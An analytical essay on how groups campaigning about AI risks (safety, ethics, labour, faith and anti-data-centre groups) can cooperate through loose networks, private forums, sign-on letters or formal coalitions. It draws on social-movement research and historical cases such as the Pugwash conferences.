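# Loose networks and formal coalitions in AI safety advocacy

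## Networks, forums and coalitions, and the groups that campaign on AI

Advocates on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) press governments, companies and the public to prevent harm from AI. Some fear that very capable systems will one day escape human control. Others object to what AI already does, such as biased sentencing software or chatbots that harm children, or fear for their jobs. They belong to many separate organisations, few of which could get a law passed alone, so they work together. Their cooperation ranges from an occasional phone call to an alliance with an office and a budget.

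Two such groups may want the same law, such as one that obliges AI companies to report dangerous failures. Each thinks the other is wrong about which dangers matter most and suspects it would withdraw once it got the clause it cared about. Their directors could discuss the bill privately and then lobby separately. They could sign a joint letter to the legislature. Or they could found an alliance with shared money and a single spokesperson. Private meetings are attractive because they are easy to arrange and abandon, but they don't commit either group to supporting the bill when it comes to a vote. An alliance is harder to leave, but it may take months to negotiate, and the bill may have failed by then.

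### Four forms of working together

Sociologists use the word "coalition" broadly. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, apply it to any arrangement in which distinct organisations pool resources for shared goals. This covers both an "event coalition" that plans a single protest and a formal, named alliance that works together for years. Narrower terms are more useful for groups that have to choose between these arrangements. The four forms below are ordered by how much control over its reputation a group gives to others.

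A loose network connects people and groups through personal contact and shared channels, such as a group chat or a mailing list. It has no membership, budget or binding decisions, and participants can leave by no longer answering messages. Taking part takes a few hours a month and hardly any money. The risk to reputation is small because outsiders rarely see the contact and everyone stays free to disagree in public.

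An informal forum is a one-off or recurring meeting, usually private, where members of rival groups talk without committing their organisations. Many forums adopt the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute, under which participants may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Any group can adopt the rule, and organisers who want more confidentiality can hold the meeting off the record instead. A forum takes more time than a network, often whole days for senior people, and somebody has to pay for rooms and travel. Participants remain completely free to dissent. The reputational risk is mostly to individuals, since a campaigner whose supporters think the other camp dishonest may have to justify the meeting to them.

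A sign-on letter is a text that any group may endorse or ignore, and endorsing it creates no further duty. The drafter does most of the work. Signing takes perhaps an hour of reading and a director's approval, and it costs no money. But the signature is public and permanent, and it appears alongside the names of all other signers, including those who join later. A group can refuse to sign, or sign and later say whatever it likes, but it usually cannot endorse only part of the letter.

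A formal coalition is a named alliance of organisations that keep their independence but share membership rules, a way of making decisions, and often staff and money. Members send people to meetings, may pay dues, and carry some of the blame for what the coalition or another member says. How far they can dissent depends on how the coalition decides what to say and do. It may require all members or a set share of them to agree, leave decisions to a steering committee, or let each member choose which campaigns to join.

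A coalition's voting rule strongly affects what it can publish. Suppose a coalition has ten members, each with a 90% chance of accepting any given statement, independently of the others. Under unanimity, it can publish only about 35% of the statements its members propose. If seven votes are enough, it can publish about 99%, but about two thirds of those will carry the name of at least one member who opposed them. Real votes are not independent, and a coalition of two camps will tend to split along the same line each time, so a rule that looks fair can leave the smaller camp repeatedly outvoted.

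In a formal coalition, a paid secretariat often does the work between meetings, and whoever pays the staff may gain a larger say than the rules intend. Part of the staff's job is to manage conflicts among members, which Levi and Murphy (2006) describe in *Coalitions of Contention* as an ongoing need.

Lobbyists in other fields face the same choice. Mahoney (2007) explains in *Networking vs. Allying*, which draws on interviews with 149 lobbyists in the United States and the European Union, that a coalition lets its members pool resources and show policymakers that their position has wide support. But joining can make a group less distinct in the eyes of politicians and other groups. In the model Hojnacki (1997) presents in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, a group weighs that loss against how much an alliance would improve its chances. Remaining distinct matters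 more to a small campaign group whose donors give because it refuses to work with technology companies than to a large union with members in every state.

Trust complicates the question of which form should come first. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services has a four-step scale for organisations that work together, running from "networking", which needs little time and limited trust, to "collaborating", which needs extensive time and very high trust. At the two lower steps, each organisation also keeps its "turf", the ground it regards as its own. Read literally, the scale implies that groups which distrust each other cannot begin with an alliance. But trust can also develop as coalition partners interact, as Van Dyke and Amos note. If that effect is strong, distrustful groups have a reason to found an alliance early and build trust within it, but if it is weak, they would do better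 to spend a few years meeting privately first.

Any of the four forms may depend on a bridge builder, a person or organisation with ties to two camps that otherwise have little contact. Ordinary interest groups build such ties even with their opponents. *The Logic of Brokerage* (2025) examines this practice using survey data on roughly 2,000 groups in seven European countries.

### Trust, information, joint action, durability

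Networks, forums and coalitions can be compared by whether they sustain trust between their members, carry information between them, produce joint action, and last. People who run coalitions will generally say that their coalitions do all four, so each criterion needs evidence that an outsider could check.

The sign of trust is repeat participation, especially after a quarrel. Steady attendance alone is weak evidence, because people also come out of habit or because a funder expects them to. If two organisations attack each other in the press in March and their directors attend the same meeting in June, some trust remains.

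The sign of information sharing is that groups warn each other in time to act, for example that a committee will vote next Tuesday or that a friendly-looking amendment would gut the bill. This is the hardest sign to observe. Formal coalitions publish briefings, but a useful phone call leaves no public record, so loose networks will tend to look less informative than they are.

Groups that want the same thing at the same time are acting jointly only if they keep a shared position under pressure. A legislator can easily try to break an alliance by offering one member the clause it most wants in exchange for dropping the rest. For example, a child safety group might get its rule on chatbots for minors if it stops supporting the reporting duty that an AI safety group wants. Its response would be better evidence of joint action than launch events are.

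A collaboration is durable if its members can still act jointly after the event, threat or grant that created it has passed. A live website is not enough to show this. A coalition that dissolves after winning the law it sought has done what its members wanted, so closure is not always failure. Closure is harder to judge when the threat returns in a new form and nobody remains to organize a response.

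### The camps

*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, a review of 80 articles by Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), found that shared ideology is one of the main influences on whether interest groups form or join coalitions. The groups that campaign on AI do not share an ideology, but they have common opponents, chiefly the investors and officials who want companies to build AI fast and with few rules.

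AI safety organisations worry mainly about severe harm from very capable AI, including loss of human control and, at the extreme, human extinction. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, traces the camp to internet forums of the 1990s and 2000s around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to effective altruism, a philosophy and social network that uses reason and evidence to try to do the most good. The camp's richest institution, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has put more than $530 million into the cause since 2016. It also funds Justen's employer, as the guide discloses. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the camp has grown and also taken up job loss, child safety and the concentration of power.

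AI safety advocates are divided over Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by seven senior staff who had left OpenAI, reportedly over safety. Many people around Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as a cautious competitor that can set standards for other companies. Outsiders have another reason for suspicion, because Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. According to Justen, a separate nonprofit vehicle reportedly took over that stake in early 2025. Outsiders such as union officials may still want evidence that the safety movement is independent of the AI industry.

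AI ethics organisations mainly address harm from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. The camp took shape in the mid-2010s, when researchers documented racial bias in facial recognition and in sentencing software. Digital rights groups, which defend privacy and civil liberties online, share much of this agenda. *Trump's AI plan: pull back restraints on tech*, from the research institute AI Now, reports that the institute, the Writers Guild of America East and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, have called for a "People's Action Plan" against the Trump administration's AI programme. Newer complaints concern energy and water use, copyright and the effect of chatbots on critical thinking.

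Many in this camp think that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI harms today, and they have quarrelled with AI safety over this for years. *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, a post from the period after ChatGPT's release, divides the debate among "doomers", "realists" and "boosters", and argues that on almost every important issue two of them agree with each other and disagree with the third. Doomers and realists both hold that AI poses serious risks, but doomers and boosters both hold that AI is advancing extremely quickly. Realists, who correspond roughly to the AI ethics camp, therefore hear much the same forecast from safety campaigners as from companies selling AI, which contributes to their distrust.

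Unions fear for their members' jobs, pay and control over their own work. Writers and musicians also object that AI companies train systems on their work without asking. The concern extends well beyond organised labour. The Miami Herald describes a musician in Boise, Idaho, who started a local group with his wife after he found that AI had made songs with copyrighted music. Unlike leaders in the other camps, union leaders answer to paying members, which limits what they can sign. Unions also have reason to wonder how much AI safety people, many of whom like new technology, care about lost jobs. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay from inside the safety camp, addresses that suspicion directly. It advises going to town halls, unions and churches, admitting to having an agenda, and building on a shared fear of concentrated power even where the reasons for it differ.

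Child safety and faith groups worry about companion chatbots, children's schooling and mental health, and the family. Some of their members took up the issue after a single shocking experience. The Miami Herald reports that an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, who had never been politically active, saw a moral danger when a friend's relationship with an AI companion nearly destroyed a marriage. Others are experienced lobbyists. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that conservative groups and advocates of children's online safety launched the Alliance for a Better Future in March 2026, days after the White House released a light-touch framework for AI. In *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026), the alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, says the country must decide whether AI will propel children forward or harm them.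 The alliance also warns of risks to workers, which brings its position close to that of the unions.

Politics keeps them apart. Justen describes the AI ethics camp as part of a broader left-leaning coalition, and a conservative church group that agrees with it about chatbots will disagree with it about much else. They can still cooperate. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups signed the same declaration of principles in March 2026.

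Another group of campaigners has grown up largely outside these organisations. The writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), calls them "AI populists", people who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power at everyone else's expense. In the United States they have mostly protested and voted against data centres, which house the computers that run AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against such projects. Most of them care about water, electricity bills and who profits. The essay, written for an AI safety audience, argues that this is no obstacle to working together, since allies can be useful without sharing one's beliefs. That seems right for a vote on a single data centre, but it is less clear whether the alliance would last if a company offered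 to pay for the water. Working with these groups also carries a reputational risk. Sun points to a petrol bomb thrown at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and to shots at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. Nearly all opponents of data centres are peaceful, but a cautious organisation will consider those attacks before it lends its name.

Staff at the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are unusual campaigners because they warn against risks that their own employers help to create. Many share the fears of the AI safety camp, and Justen notes that some of Anthropic's safety staff have written openly about whether they should work there. Company staff may know what a new system does months before the public can use it, but they also stand to lose the most by saying so. Other campaigners cannot easily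 tell a candid insider from one who passes on what the company would like them to believe. A formal coalition of organisations has little room for these staff because they cannot commit their employers to anything. A private meeting under the Chatham House Rule may be the only one of the four forms they can join without risking their jobs.

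## What research on social movements says about coalitions

Sociologists have studied alliances among unions, churches, peace campaigns and women's organisations since the 1960s, mostly to learn why groups join them. Van Dyke and Amos group the reasons into five factors: social ties, organisational structure, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. Far fewer researchers have asked how a coalition's form affects what happens to it later. Their work consists of case studies, a few surveys and some theory.

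### Why coalitions form

Groups tend to join coalitions with people they already know. Corrigall-Brown and Meyer found that past collaborations and the personal connections of five activists explained which organisations took part in Win Without War, an American coalition against the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Poor communication can also damage a coalition after it forms. In the 1960s, American supporters of the civil rights movement in Northern Ireland sometimes learned of their partners' protests from the newspaper, which contributed to the coalition's collapse.

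A group's structure affects its coalition work partly because coalitions need people to attend meetings, and a group with a clear division of labour can spare a delegate. A group that campaigns on several issues also has more in common with others. *Coalition work among environmental groups*, a survey of group leaders, found more coalition work where professional leaders had ties to other organisations. Groups that take every decision together often struggle in coalitions, presumably because their delegates can promise very little without consulting the group first.

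McCammon and Van Dyke's comparison of published case studies found that shared ideology alone was sometimes enough to produce a coalition. Groups can also deliberately move closer together. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, at first could not work together because they disagreed about the proper roles of men and women. They began to cooperate after the suffragists changed their argument to stress the special knowledge women would bring to politics.

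Both threats and opportunities in the political environment can lead groups to form coalitions. Van Dyke studied sixty years of protest on American campuses and found that hostile university administrations brought together groups from the same movement, while a more powerful enemy, such as the Reagan administration, brought together groups from different movements. By analogy, one AI company's misconduct might unite the safety groups, but it would probably take a hostile national government to bring in the unions. *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation* (2023), a study of the American abortion rights movement before the Supreme Court's 1973 ruling in its favour, describes coalitions that arose from opportunities. Groups moved into a new political arena, lacked the resources to succeed there, and looked for a partner that had them.

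Poor groups have the most to gain from pooling resources, but coalition work takes money and staff time, so coalitions form more often when money is plentiful. Unequal resources can also lead the poorer partner to change its message. Bob's research shows that the Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, played down their main goal, autonomy, and emphasised pollution to win the support of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. The AI safety camp has rich donors, so a small digital rights group might reasonably fear that it would end up campaigning on its partner's issue.

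### How much agreement a coalition needs

The campaign for pure food in the United States is good evidence that coalition partners need not first agree on what the problem is. Haydu (2012), in *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906*, examined how the campaign's member groups explained adulterated food to themselves and to the public. The Farmers' Alliance blamed big business in the East. The temperance union argued that impure food gave people diseased appetites and led them to drink. The National Consumers' League held that women had to act because they protected the household. Haydu concluded that these differences broadened the coalition and helped to win the Food and Drug Act of 1906. Women's groups did much of the connecting work by translating the issue into the language of motherhood, which brought in new supporters and new tactics.

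On 15 February 2003, some 70,000 people marched in Amsterdam against the coming war in Iraq, as part of a worldwide day of protest. *Quarrelling and Protesting* (2011) reconstructs the preparations from interviews with the organisers, newspaper coverage and a survey of marchers. Quarrels among the organisers as they tried to form a coalition affected the recruitment of marchers, the mix of people who came and the press attention the march received. Van Dyke and Amos cite related research which found that conflicts over strategy and message made it harder for the same coalition to mobilise people. Nobody knows how many people would have marched if the organisers had got along, and the turnout was large despite their quarrels.

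Van Dyke and Amos explain the difference between the two cases by how closely the partners worked together. Groups in a loose or temporary alliance can each campaign in their own way, so they need only a rough fit in ideology and culture. A closer fit is needed when groups attend the same meetings and plan the same events, because they have to settle questions that looser allies can leave open. This explanation is plausible, but the cases also differed in how much time the partners had. The food campaigners had more than twenty years to find a way of working together, while the Dutch organisers had a fixed date and a war approaching, so the shortage of time may have caused some of the harm.

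If the explanation is right, safety groups, unions and churches could all support a reporting duty for AI companies for different reasons. Scholars who propose "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy recommend a similar approach. A joint office would be harder for these groups to run, because its staff would have to decide whether each press release should open with the risk of extinction or with discrimination.

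### Bridge builders

Obach's *Labor and the Environmental Movement* shows how bridge builders work through a story from Fulton County, a rural part of upstate New York with several leather tanneries. Sandy Fonda chaired a small environmental group called the Rainbow Alliance. Bill Towne was a district manager for UNITE, the textile workers' union. Through the 1980s they fought over the tanneries' pollution. The owners told their workers that the cost of cleaning up would close the plants, and the union allied with the owners. At one press conference Towne slammed the door in Fonda's face.

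Both knew people in a statewide network of unions and environmental groups who kept telling each that the other was worth talking to. Both refused until 1989, when they agreed to appear at a workshop the network sponsored. Each faced hard questions there from the other's side. A year later both happened to become trustees of the local community college. They ended up on the same side of a dispute over its funding, and started to talk about the tanneries as well.

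By the mid-1990s the relationship had changed what their organisations did. The state proposed a stricter water standard that the union had helped to block a decade earlier. The owners again warned of job losses, but this time the union backed the environmentalists, and at a public hearing Towne read out what the owners had once said they would accept. Workers began to report violations to the union, which passed the reports to Fonda's group and received technical help in return. When owners asked Towne to get the environmentalists to drop their lawsuits, he refused. The collaboration was very successful judged by repeat contact after a quarrel, useful warnings and a position held under pressure, but it took about six years and depended on an accident at a college.

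Obach found that "coalition brokers", his term for bridge builders, describe an issue in terms that each side accepts and look for "bridge issues" that matter to both. Toxic chemicals are one such issue, because they pollute rivers and also harm the workers who handle them. Brokers include citizens' groups and workplace health advocates.

Without brokers to connect them, groups that might seem natural allies can fail to work together. Feminist organisations never joined a strike by day care workers in Berlin, and Ferree and Roth found that nobody inside those organisations had the connections to make the strikers' case. Co-authorship data on AI researchers suggest a similar shortage of brokers between the safety and ethics camps.

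Brokers connect groups by lending their credibility. In the model that Henry and colleagues developed from research on regional planning in California, trust passes along a chain: a group trusts a stranger when somebody it trusts vouches for them. *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025), a literature scan that ORS Impact staff compiled with AI tools and then checked, gives this process a large role. Trust probably weakens at each step, though. A union leader may accept a friend's word that a safety researcher is honest and still doubt that the researcher's funders will care about jobs next year. The chain also fails if the broker leaves or if one side decides that the broker is now loyal to the other.

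Neutral intermediaries may be less useful for building coalitions than those who take a position. Cruz Rodrigues and colleagues, whose work appears in ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), found that coalition building was associated with "policy entrepreneurs", who push a position and gather people around it, but not with "policy brokers", who manage conflict and negotiate solutions. The people who urged Fonda and Towne to meet were closer to entrepreneurs, because they wanted a labour and environmental alliance and hoped to recruit both of them.

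### Hidden power and visible rules

A network with no office or voting rule isn't necessarily more equal than a formal coalition. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972), Jo Freeman drew on her experience of the American women's liberation movement, which preferred small groups without leaders, to argue that any group that meets for long will develop a structure. If it adopts no formal rules, power goes to an informal elite, typically friends who talk to each other outside the meetings. Newcomers can't challenge these people, because nobody elected them and nobody admits that they are in charge. Freeman thought such groups were good at getting women to talk about their lives but not "very good for getting things done".

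"The Tyranny of Structurelessness" by Jo Freeman argues that a group without formal structure can work if it is small, its members are similar, and they communicate constantly while working on one specific task. Freeman observed that the number of necessary conversations grows so fast with size that such a group can include everyone only up to about five people. Larger groups succeed when they consist of several overlapping small ones.

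Cathy Levine (1974), in *The Tyranny of Tyranny*, replied that small leaderless groups were a deliberate strategy that Freeman had maligned. The two disagree mainly about what a movement is for. A small group already serves a movement that aims to change how its members live and treat each other, but Freeman's complaint is hard to answer if the aim is to pass a law by a certain date. Freeman's warning applies with some force to AI safety, where many of the people who run organisations, make grants and advise officials know each other socially. An outside group that joins such a network may never learn where its members made a decision.

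Some evidence on turnout favours a modest amount of structure. Jones and colleagues compared 14 protest events and found that coalitions drew more people when one organisation led the planning and the others concentrated on mobilising. The sample is small, and turnout is only one kind of success. But the result makes sense, because partners who divide the work this way have less to quarrel about than partners who, like the Dutch organisers, try to plan everything together.

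Formal organisations also seem to reach different people. *Mixing with the crowd* draws on surveys of 16,134 participants in 76 demonstrations in nine European countries. Crowds recruited by organisations were more mixed in education than crowds whose members mobilised each other informally, but the mix of social classes hardly differed. A campaign that recruits through friends will tend to find people with similar education, which is a weakness if it wants to persuade a legislator that ordinary voters share its worries.

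### The cost of belonging

*Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1986) describes why formal coalitions can be hard to sustain. Threats and opportunities bring groups together partly because supporters give more when defeat or victory seems near, so organisations compete less for donations and can afford joint work. Once the threat or opportunity passes, donations fall, but the coalition still needs meetings, staff and contributions, and each member must also look after its own survival. Disagreements that seemed unimportant during the emergency return while members are deciding whether to keep supporting the coalition.

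Organisations in a coalition also need to remain distinct. Hathaway and Meyer (1993) studied groups that lobbied for peace in Washington in the 1980s and described what they called "cooperative differentiation". The groups showed a united front to politicians while stressing their differences to their own members and donors. An AI safety group could do the same by backing a joint bill in the legislature and explaining in its own newsletter why the bill falls short. This works best when neither audience sees what the other is told, which is less likely now that newsletters are online.

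Obach calls the underlying problem the "coalition contradiction". The narrower the identity that attracts a group's supporters, the less the group overlaps with potential partners. Unions have less of this problem because workers belong through their workplace. Towne could therefore ally with environmentalists without worrying that workers would resign, while Fonda had to worry that her members would see cooperation with the union as a betrayal and leave. Most AI campaign groups also risk losing members over an alliance, and some depend on a few large donors, whose departure would be worse.

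Levi and Murphy's study of the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle distinguishes event coalitions from enduring ones. Partners in a single protest can leave money, leadership and long-term aims unsettled, but partners who intend to stay together need rules for these matters and enough commitment to accept decisions they dislike. According to *Blue-Green Coalitions*, the mainstream environmental organisations and the unions had very little direct working contact, although the Seattle protests became famous for uniting "Teamsters and turtles" (unionists and environmentalists). A few years later, the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, supported oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge because they expected it to create jobs, and the dispute badly damaged the alliance. Both sides had opposed the WTO, but marching together had not given them a way to settle other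 conflicts.

Mahoney's work on networking and allying helps to explain why many groups network without joining a coalition. Groups join coalitions for money, political contacts and information, but a group that wants only information can often get it by telephone. According to ORS Impact's summary, Mahoney found that coalitions are more likely in political systems with direct elections, where lawmakers must justify their votes to the public. An AI group that advises civil servants on technical standards therefore has less reason to join a coalition than one that wants a state legislature to pass a bill.

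### Who should run it

Groups that decide to ally must also decide how to run the alliance. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) describes three arrangements. Members can govern the network together, one member can lead it, or they can set up a separate administrative body. The most suitable arrangement depends on how widely members trust each other, how many there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much the joint task requires skills they lack.

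Provan and Kenis proposed that shared governance suits a handful of organisations that trust one another widely and agree strongly. A lead organisation suits a moderate number of members who trust each other little, as long as most of them trust the leader. They expected a separate body to be able to handle many members and complex tasks, but to need a fair amount of trust and agreement already. They drew these propositions from earlier research on networks, mostly in public services, and did not test them.

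On this theory, a neutral secretariat works best for members who already get on reasonably well, so it may not suit groups that distrust each other, even though it seems the fairest option. A lead organisation needs less agreement, but it has to belong to one camp or the other.

According to the labour historian Jeremy Brecher, America's main union federation had repeatedly failed to reach consensus on environmental issues. The United Steelworkers allied with the Sierra Club on their own, created an organisation and a message, and planned to invite other unions afterwards. This let them take a position on global warming without weakening it to win every union's agreement. Other unions could still stay out, but they lost the chance to shape the platform.

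ORS Impact describes arrangements between a loose network and a formal coalition. In one, a lead agency handles administration without controlling policy. In another, the "opt-in" model, a central body sets strategy and members join the campaigns they like. The opt-in model seems the most promising for a coalition of rivals because members can skip a campaign they dislike without leaving the coalition. Its drawback is that every member can also skip the difficult campaigns.

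### Twenty groups and one text

A central hub can reduce the time organisations spend keeping in touch. If 20 organisations each keep a link with every other, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links. If each deals only with a hub, such as a secretariat, there are 20. If each link requires a half-hour call every month, each organisation spends nine and a half hours a month on calls without a hub. With one, each spends half an hour and the hub's staff spend ten hours.

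That saving is the main argument for a secretariat, but having one also gives its staff a great deal of influence. All news passes through them, and they can delay it or leave things out. If the grant that pays them ends, the 20 groups lose touch unless some have kept up links of their own. Most networks lie between these extremes, with a few pairs of groups that talk often and many that never do.

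Suppose the 20 groups want to publish a text, and each backs it with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The probability that all 20 back it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, compared with 35% for a coalition of ten. If the text needs support from only 90% of members, or 18 groups, the probability rises to about 68%. In roughly four out of five of those successes, at least one member will have opposed a text that carries its name. A sign-on letter, which needs no vote, would collect 18 signatures on average.

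These figures depend heavily on each group's assumed probability of support. If it is 0.8, which is not pessimistic for groups that distrust each other, unanimity succeeds about 1% of the time and the 90% rule about 21%. The letter still collects 16 signatures on average.

Real groups also consult their friends, share funders and follow prominent allies, so their decisions are correlated. Suppose instead that the 20 groups form two camps, one of 12 and one of 8, and that each camp decides as a bloc and backs the text with probability 0.9.

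| Way of deciding | Groups decide independently | Two camps decide as blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 12% succeed | 81% succeed |
| At least 18 of 20 | 68% succeed | 81% succeed |
| Sign-on letter | 18 signatures on average | 18 signatures on average |

With blocs, unanimity becomes much easier to reach, and the 90% rule gives no advantage over it because the text fails if either camp rejects it. Relaxing the rule helps a coalition with a few scattered objectors, but not one with a single deep division, unless the threshold falls so low that the larger camp can win alone. The letter changes in a similar way, though its average doesn't show it. It gets all 20 signatures 81% of the time, and otherwise usually gets the signatures of only one camp, which shows legislators where the movement is divided.

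The example also leaves out bargaining. A real text changes as members object to it, which makes agreement more likely than the figures suggest, though often by making the text vaguer. Unanimity gives every member a veto, which a member may use to win a concession on something else. A group's support can also depend on who else has signed. An AI ethics group that would endorse a text from a union may refuse the same text from a safety organisation.

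### How coalitions end

The Wisconsin Labor-Environmental Network lasted ten years. Obach (1999) found that regular interaction led its member unions and environmental groups to act on issues on which they had previously taken no stand. Unions provided support staff and means of communication. When those resources declined, ideological differences and poor communication became harder to manage, and the network collapsed. Trust had grown within the coalition, but it did not make up for the loss of staff. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it suggests that any coalition with a single main supporter should find a second.

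A coalition can weaken when it loses the opponent that united its members. United for Peace and Justice, a coalition against the Iraq war, began in October 2002 with more than 70 organisations and grew to more than 1,400 member groups, according to WAMC's *U.S. Peace Movement Shifts Focus Amid Changing Face of War* (2013). In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, Heaney and Rojas (2011) traced the wider movement's decline using their own observation, interviews with leaders and 5,398 surveys of demonstrators. The surveys covered 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, according to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011). Many demonstrators were Democrats who had marched largely against a Republican president. They stopped coming after Barack Obama's election, although the occupation of Iraq continued and Obama escalated the war in Afghanistan. Broad coalitions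 weakened, and smaller, more radical ones replaced them.

Truthdig's *Democrats Abandon the Anti-War Movement* reports that Democrats' participation in antiwar activities fell from 37% in January 2009 to 19% in November, while the share of third-party members rose from 16% to 34%. In a February 2010 letter to members, *United for Peace & Justice Revamps Operations Into Network; Promotes Volunteerism*, the leaders of the United for Peace and Justice coalition offered another explanation, that the economic crisis had drawn attention away from peace. Both causes probably contributed. A recession should have kept supporters of every party at home, so the change in the party mix supports Heaney and Rojas's partisan explanation, but the most radical members might have been the last to leave whatever the cause.

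Van Dyke and Amos describe the outcome as the dissolution of a coalition, but the letter shows a more gradual change at United for Peace and Justice. The coalition had a large debt and was already run entirely by volunteers. In November 2009 it asked its members whether it should continue as a coalition, become a network or dissolve. Just over 80 groups answered, a small fraction of the membership, and most of them wanted it to continue. The steering committee then voted 14 to 5 for a volunteer network that kept an elected committee and annual dues. The organisation survived, but on a much smaller scale. Its *Who We Are* now describes a volunteer committee that meets weekly and decides by consensus, with one part-time employee.

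Personal ties can also limit the damage when a coalition breaks up. Heaney and Rojas's *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (2008) examined an earlier split between United for Peace and Justice and a rival coalition, Act Now to Stop War and End Racism. The split weakened ties between organisations that had worked together, but older connections softened the effect. Groups about to found an alliance therefore have a reason to keep up their direct contacts, even though a secretariat makes those contacts seem unnecessary.

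The American abortion rights movement could have faded after its victory in 1973, when courts legalised abortion nationally. Staggenborg (1991), in *The Pro-Choice Movement*, credits its survival to professional leaders and formal structures, together with grassroots support and continued threats from opponents. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* puts more weight on the opponents, who gave activists new work by blockading clinics and cutting public funding. The two explanations are compatible if threats give a movement a reason to act and formal structure lets it respond. The antiwar coalition also had a formal structure, but many of its supporters no longer saw a threat.

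### Which coalitions win

Researchers have disagreed about whether coalitions influence policy. Several studies found no link between joining a coalition and winning, or even a negative one, while others found that coalitions helped, especially large ones whose members agreed. The kinds of fights that coalitions take on could explain some of the disagreement. Hojnacki found that organisations are more likely to join alliances when their opponents are strong. Coalitions therefore face more than their share of hard fights, so a simple count of wins and losses will make them look less effective than they are.

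For *Power to the Partners* (2025), the largest recent study, Dwidar spent seven years recording the behaviour of more than 1,700 coalitions and 20,000 organisations that campaigned for social and economic justice in American national politics. Dwidar compared the coalitions' members, money, messages and goals, and concluded that they succeed systematically only when they bring together organisations with diverse backgrounds and specialities, and have structures that help members learn from each other and adapt. Money, timing and well-connected partners also mattered, but less.

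The successful coalitions Dwidar describes include both formal and temporary ones. Voces Verdes, a standing coalition of Latino community organisations and businesses, has campaigned on clean air and energy policy since 2009. The Coalition Against Religious Discrimination united a changing set of organisations in a dozen campaigns from the late 1990s. The book opens with Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, a bipartisan coalition of roughly forty groups. It spent more than six million dollars and in 2022 defeated a constitutional amendment that would have let the state's lawmakers ban abortion. A yes-or-no vote on a fixed date suits a coalition of unlikely partners well, since they only need to agree on how to vote.

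These findings give AI safety groups a reason to seek allies among unions and churches, whose members and expertise differ from their own. But Dwidar studied organisations that speak for marginalised communities, which join coalitions partly to make up for what they lack. Only a quarter of such groups employ lobbyists, compared with 54% of mainstream interest groups. A well-funded AI safety organisation with its own lobbyists would gain more from a partner's members and reputation than from its staff.

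Van Dyke and Amos acknowledge that little of this research compares forms directly. They describe research on how a coalition's form affects its success as limited, and call for more work on how its structure affects how long it lasts. They note that few scholars have studied coalitions on the right, so there is little evidence to apply to the conservative and faith groups that now campaign on AI. Dwidar's data improve the evidence on whether coalitions succeed, but not on whether they survive when their members distrust each other.

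Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether formal rules help coalitions last, because groups choose their form. Organisations that already trust each other are more likely to found a formal coalition, so its survival may owe more to earlier friendships than to its rules. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare alliances that began with similar levels of trust, money and threat but organised themselves differently. They would also need records of private meetings. The literature has few of these beyond stories such as that of Fonda and Towne, which people usually tell after things have gone well.

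## Pugwash and the AI dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Informal forums are most useful to people whose organisations could never join the same alliance, and scientists from states hostile to each other are an extreme case. During the Cold War, governments on both sides watched nuclear scientists as possible subversives, but from 1957 Soviet and Western scientists met regularly at the Pugwash conferences to discuss nuclear weapons. Since 2023, Chinese and Western computer scientists have met in a similar way at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

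### How Pugwash worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was much larger than its designers expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one of the crew. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto urging scientists from East and West to meet. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the conference.

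*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the conferences were run. The organisers invited scientists as individuals, never as representatives of a government or group. A Continuing Committee chose the participants, topics and venue. It began with three Britons, an American and a Soviet scientist, and grew in 1958 to nine members, three from each country. The annual conferences lasted three to five days, and the debates were private and often heated. Afterwards the organisers published a statement of findings and recommendations.

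Pugwash kept its discussions private, but it was less secretive than a meeting under the Chatham House Rule because outsiders could learn who had attended. After the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, it printed a list of participants in its newsletter alongside the press statement (Pugwash, 1963).

The committee sent its publications to heads of state, but participants also spread ideas themselves. D. G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, wrote notes on the two conferences held in England in August and September 1962. In *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, Brennan (1963) explains that he first showed them to a few people around the institute, then circulated them a little further eight months later because some points seemed worth reporting elsewhere. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash until 1973, described it in 1967 as an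 unofficial channel in which people could air ideas before governments took them up.

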